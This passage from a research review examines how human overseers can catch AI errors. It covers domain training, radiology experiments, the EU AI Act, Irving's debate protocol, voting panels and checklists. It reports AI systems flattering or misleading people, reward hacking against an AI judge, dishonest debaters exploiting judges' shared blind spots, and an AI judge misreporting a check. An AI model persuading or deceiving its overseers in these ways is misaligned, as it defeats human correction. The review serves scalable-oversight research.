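*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that knowledge of the subject helped people distinguish an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones. Its 205 participants rated their trust in the system's explanations of right and wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally (averages of 4.59 and 4.53). When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. Familiarity with AI also seemed to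 help a little, but too few participants had very low or very high familiarity to be sure.

In this study, relying on their own knowledge helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones mainly by raising their trust in the right ones. Their trust in wrong answers was about the same whether they relied on their own knowledge or on the explanation, presumably because some were sure of a wrong answer and trusted the AI system when it agreed with them. Participants relied on their own knowledge in only about a fifth of their judgements, which is unsurprising because they could do so only when they already had a view about the answer.

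The two studies' results on formal education conflict. In Li's study, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems less often than people with less education (4.6% compared with 10.7%), but in Fan's study, people with a degree were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than people without one.

The kind of expertise probably explains part of the difference. A programmer can tell whether code is well written, but that skill may not help them notice that someone has tampered with the information the assistant used. Li and colleagues suggest that their professionals examined the quality of the output but didn't question the process behind it. By contrast, someone who knows the answer to one of Fan's questions can compare it with the assistant's answer.

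The task may matter as much as the expertise. Fan's participants only had to evaluate explanations, while Li's were choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers asked Li's participants only afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. An expert focused on finishing the work may never use the knowledge that would expose the error.

### Clinicians with more and less experience

Radiologists' expertise should help them catch an AI system's errors on breast scans, because they can examine the same scans themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

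*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented cases. Each case had a written report of the findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten trainees were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

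| Experiment | Readers | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| | moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| | very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 points |
| | advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 point |

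Dratsch's three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI advice was right. Experience helped when the advice was wrong, so a hospital that checked its readers only on cases with correct advice would miss this benefit.

Even then, the very experienced readers did only about as well as the supposed AI system would have done alone, and the other groups did worse. Since 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a reader who copied all 40 would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%.

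The advanced trainees did much better without distrusting the AI system in general. Their median confidence in its estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early trainees. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training in a subject can improve discernment.

The study is small, and the researchers could not assign experience at random. But both groups were trainees in the same specialty, so they probably differed less from the start than doctors and bookkeepers would. The advanced group had more years of practice and had also done the placement, so it is unclear which helped.

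The task was also easier to check than reading real mammograms, because the reports already described the findings in words and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. A trainee who knew what the described features meant could see that the number didn't fit. Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the features themselves, which may be why even the very experienced ones often followed bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify.

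Radiologists can also sometimes find out from a biopsy whether they were right, an advantage that few overseers of general-purpose AI systems have.

### What the law requires and what training needs

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. It lists awareness of automation bias among the things overseers need. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not prescribe a curriculum.

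Awareness alone would be an inadequate standard. The doctors in Qazi's trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, and would look well qualified on paper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The most demanding form of oversight they describe amounts to discernment, since it requires people to overrule wrong output while continuing to trust correct output.

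The evidence favours training overseers in the subject that the AI system advises on, especially in how to check its output against the evidence. Knowledge of AI is not a good substitute. Someone overseeing a system that reads mammograms probably needs to be able to read them too, and a short course is unlikely to make a bookkeeper competent to do so.

Overseers also need to practise with advice that is sometimes wrong and then see the right answer. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and training clinicians to look for contradictions between the advice and the patient's condition. It does not test these methods, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues give reason to expect some benefit from feedback. A few medical schools may already be moving toward such training. *Diagnostic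 reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then practised diagnosis with a chatbot.

The errors in such practice should be unpredictable, and some should come after a long run of good advice. Otherwise overseers could learn to assume that a system with a good record is safe, as participants seem to have learned from feedback in the third experiment.

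A final test of overseers' discernment should mix right advice with wrong. Asking them whether they feel more careful would not be enough. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack while seeing repeated or interruptive warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not test whether these people then caught more attacks.

Training would also need updating whenever the AI system changes. A course might warn overseers about flattery, the tactic most closely associated with success in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed. But on the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. When GPT-5 argued for a false answer, it relied more on misleading statements, which even the researchers found hard to identify consistently.

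## Can the oversight procedure make up for the errors that training leaves?

Even after a good course, the bookkeeper will get some questions wrong, such as whether the infection drug works. Developers could send her on another course or change the oversight procedure so that it reaches the right answer despite some of her mistakes.

### A debate that allows for mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a debate designed to make up for the errors that training leaves. In the theory behind debate, a hard claim is broken into a huge number of small questions that people can answer. For example, whether the migraine tablet works might depend on whether the two groups of patients were alike at the start and whether many dropped out. Asking people every question would be impractical, so the debaters' arguments determine which few the judge answers.

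Random errors average out if the judge answers enough questions, so Irving is more concerned with systematic ones. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. The debate has three steps:

1. Bob sees the claim and chooses a set of questions, which may make up no more than a share ε of all questions.
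2. Alice and Bob debate, and the judge answers the questions that the debate turns on.
3. Whenever one of those questions is in Bob's set, he may replace the judge's answer with any other.

If no more than a share ε of the judge's answers are wrong, Bob can put all the wrong ones in his set, and Alice can't win by relying on them. She can win only with an argument that still holds whichever share ε of the answers is removed.

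Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may replace ten answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of five steps, he can win by replacing one answer, even if her claim is true. If she has eleven lines of evidence, each sufficient by itself and none sharing a question with another, at least one will be left intact.

Bob's set would usually be too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a particular question is in the set. He returns to his original state after each answer, so his answers can't depend on earlier questions. To check that the set is small enough, developers ask Cliff about a random sample of questions. But this requires Cliff to work out a great deal in advance.

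The protocol makes it harder to win with a false claim, but true claims with little support will also lose. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised the related worry that the questions that bear on one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could replace every answer that matters. For example, all possible questions about one migraine trial would probably fit within 1% of the questions that people normally answer.

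Dai also asked how to measure ε when the true answers are unknown. Irving suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this second method isn't ideal, since it sets ε by what keeps the debates useful rather than by what is safe.

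### What a course does to ε

Domain training could help this protocol by lowering ε. Suppose the bookkeeper starts out wrong on 50 of the 1,000 questions, scattered over many subjects. After a course she is wrong on only 20, all about studies that are sound despite lacking a control group. Bob now needs to replace 20 answers instead of 50, so Alice can win with 21 separate lines of evidence instead of 51.

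However, the debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. The bookkeeper is wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions, but if a system learns to steer half of the questions towards sound studies without a control group, she will be wrong half the time. Before the course, her mistakes were scattered, so the system would have had to find them one by one. Irving makes the general point that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee a low one on the questions that arise in debate.

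A predictable blind spot also has advantages. Irving notes that Bob, if his abilities are limited, can only allow for errors he can describe efficiently. A blind spot such as "sound studies without a control group" has a short description, while 50 unrelated mistakes would need a long one. The course's designers may also know about the blind spot and could send the questions it affects to a specialist. Irving's protocol is meant for errors in unknown places, and he hopes developers can deal with known ones by other means.

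Developers can see which questions trained debaters raise, so they could test graduates of a course on those questions. Irving's proposal is still theoretical, since he reports no experiment with people and his result assumes debaters of unlimited ability.

### Opponents and extra rounds

Simpler changes to the procedure have also been tested. Kenton and colleagues found that training a single model to please an AI judge led to reward hacking, and that adding an opponent reduced it. As described earlier, letting the first debater reply also made up for much of the weakness of a judge that could hardly reason. But Kenton and colleagues found that this judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training. Their reliability started lower than that of the stronger judge's verdicts without the reply, and fell about as fast.

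An opponent may matter less if the judge keeps learning. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports a small experiment with AI judges and images. When the judge stayed fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the AI agents became more capable, while debate did not. When the judge trained continually against the agents it faced, debate was about as effective as consultancy. An overseer who takes one course and then works for a year is more like the fixed judge, so she may need the opponent more.

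Some rules can replace a lesson. Judges in the 2023 story debates often stopped too soon, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes making them wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds. A developer can build this rule into the software, so the judge doesn't have to remember it.

### Voting and discussion

Another safeguard is to ask several people. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. They counted the votes in each group, first equally and then in proportion to each judge's stated confidence. The first row of the table pools all 324 judges from the three experiments that supplied the groups.

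| | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares the same groups before and after they read the debate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Individual judges also improved, by about ten points. The groups improved more because voting magnifies whatever most judges tend to do. It lowered accuracy before the debate, when slightly under half of the individual judges were right, and raised it afterward, when more than half were.

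The gap of about seven points between weighted groups and individuals after the debate is a fairer measure of the effect of voting. With 72 groups, the margin of error on the groups' accuracy is about eleven points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final score by just two groups.

Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In another part of the study, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Seven people changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Among those with a false general belief about the technology, accuracy stayed at 48%, but average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100.

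AISI cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved collective accuracy. Carro's groups were too small, and their discussions too short, to settle whether discussion helps. Still, a developer who wants to use several judges has more reason to collect their votes separately than to have them meet.

### When everyone takes the same course

Majority voting helps only when judges are right more than half the time. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* stresses that the benefit also depends on the judges' errors being independent.

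A course can leave judges right more than half the time on most questions but less than half the time on a few. In the invented example below, each untrained judge is right 65% of the time on every question, independently of the others. Each trained judge is right 90% of the time on four questions in five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, where the rule they all learned gives the wrong answer.

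| Judges on the panel | Majority correct, untrained | Majority correct, same course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 74% |
| 3 | 72% | 78% |
| 7 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 94% | 80% |

The course raises a single judge's accuracy by nine points but lowers the accuracy of the panel of 25 by fourteen. Adding more graduates of the same course can't raise the panel above 80%, because nearly all of them get the same fifth of the questions wrong. Weighting votes by confidence would do no better if graduates are as sure of their answers to those questions as to the others. AISI asks whether developers should give less weight to poorly calibrated raters, but this would not help if every rater were overconfident about the same cases.

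The example exaggerates the harm the course does, because untrained people share errors too. On the hardest of Liu's detective stories, most judges chose the wrong suspect, and a large panel would almost certainly have done the same. Shared beliefs also affected Carro's groups. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 31 of the 36 groups where most members began with a true general belief, and in 16 of the 36 where most began with a false one.

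Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of judges with the same training. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that when several copies judged the same answers, their errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At those correlations, seven copies provide about as much information as 1.0 to 1.4 independent judges. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent, at least when all the models received the same instructions. People vary more than copies of a model, but a shared checklist or set of instructions might reduce that variation.

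### Different courses for different judges

Developers could keep much of the benefit of training by giving panel members different courses. Suppose three courses are each as good as the one in the table, but each fails on a different fifth of the questions. A panel with one graduate of each course would be correct about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for three graduates of the same course. A persuader would also have to fool two judges with different weaknesses to win.

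No experiment has tested this with people, but Carro and colleagues found some support for it among AI judges. They formed panels of seven, instructing four judges to hold one belief and three to hold the opposite. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave way to the majority during discussion 16.5% of the time if they were right and 8.6% if they were wrong. When the panel mixed several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help the others. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

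Carro and colleagues also describe *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that majority voting will preserve an error that most of the jury shares, as it did in Carro's uniform AI panels. They think a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater could find matters most. Carro's debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned, so the results describe average performance.

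*RoPoLL* presents a method of combining AI judges' scores that tolerates corruption of up to half the panel, whereas a single corrupted judge can badly distort a simple average. This method would protect a panel against a few careless or compromised members, but not if most members had learned the same misleading rule.

### Checklists and attention to evidence

Judges sometimes fail because they overlook an argument they know enough to understand. In the 2023 story debates, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of their mistaken verdicts, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks. An on-screen prompt might help with such mistakes more cheaply than a training course.

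Results from Liu and colleagues' detective debates hint that the prompt should direct judges to physical evidence. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity.

The researchers warn that this is only an association. Careful readers may be more likely to mention physical evidence and more likely to be right. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty, and physical evidence may have been more prominent in the easier ones. If these 242 judges were about as accurate as the whole sample, about one in six, or roughly 40 people, cited physical evidence.

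Even if attention to physical evidence did cause the better verdicts, a persuader could learn to fake such evidence, just like any other cue. Liu's debaters could not invent evidence such as a footprint because they had to keep to the facts of the story.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side. They cite proposals by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich for checklists in court, and report that such methods have made different judges' decisions more consistent. But more consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. A checklist that leads every judge to overlook the same thing could make a panel worse in the same way a shared training course could.

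The eyewitness experiments are better tests. The I-I-Eye aid, which told mock jurors in what order to examine an identification, made them much more discerning, but simply asking jurors to assess the evidence before the verdict had mixed results. This suggests that a checklist should tell judges what to examine and how it bears on the verdict. Judges also have to carry out the checks properly. The AI judge failed to do this when it wrote in its table of checks that a program contained a rule that was not there.

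Checklists take time, which matters when developers need many judgements. AISI asks whether extra time for reflection improves training enough to justify collecting fewer judgements. It also suggests that an ideal judge would decide very easy and very hard questions quickly and spend longer on those in between. Requiring a checklist for every question would waste judges' time on the very easy and very hard ones.

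A randomised trial of training that used Liu's public debates could also test a checklist, both alone and combined with the lesson. It could measure how often judges are right and how often their errors coincide. A developer planning to use panels of judges might then prefer a method that helps each judge slightly less but leaves their mistakes more varied.
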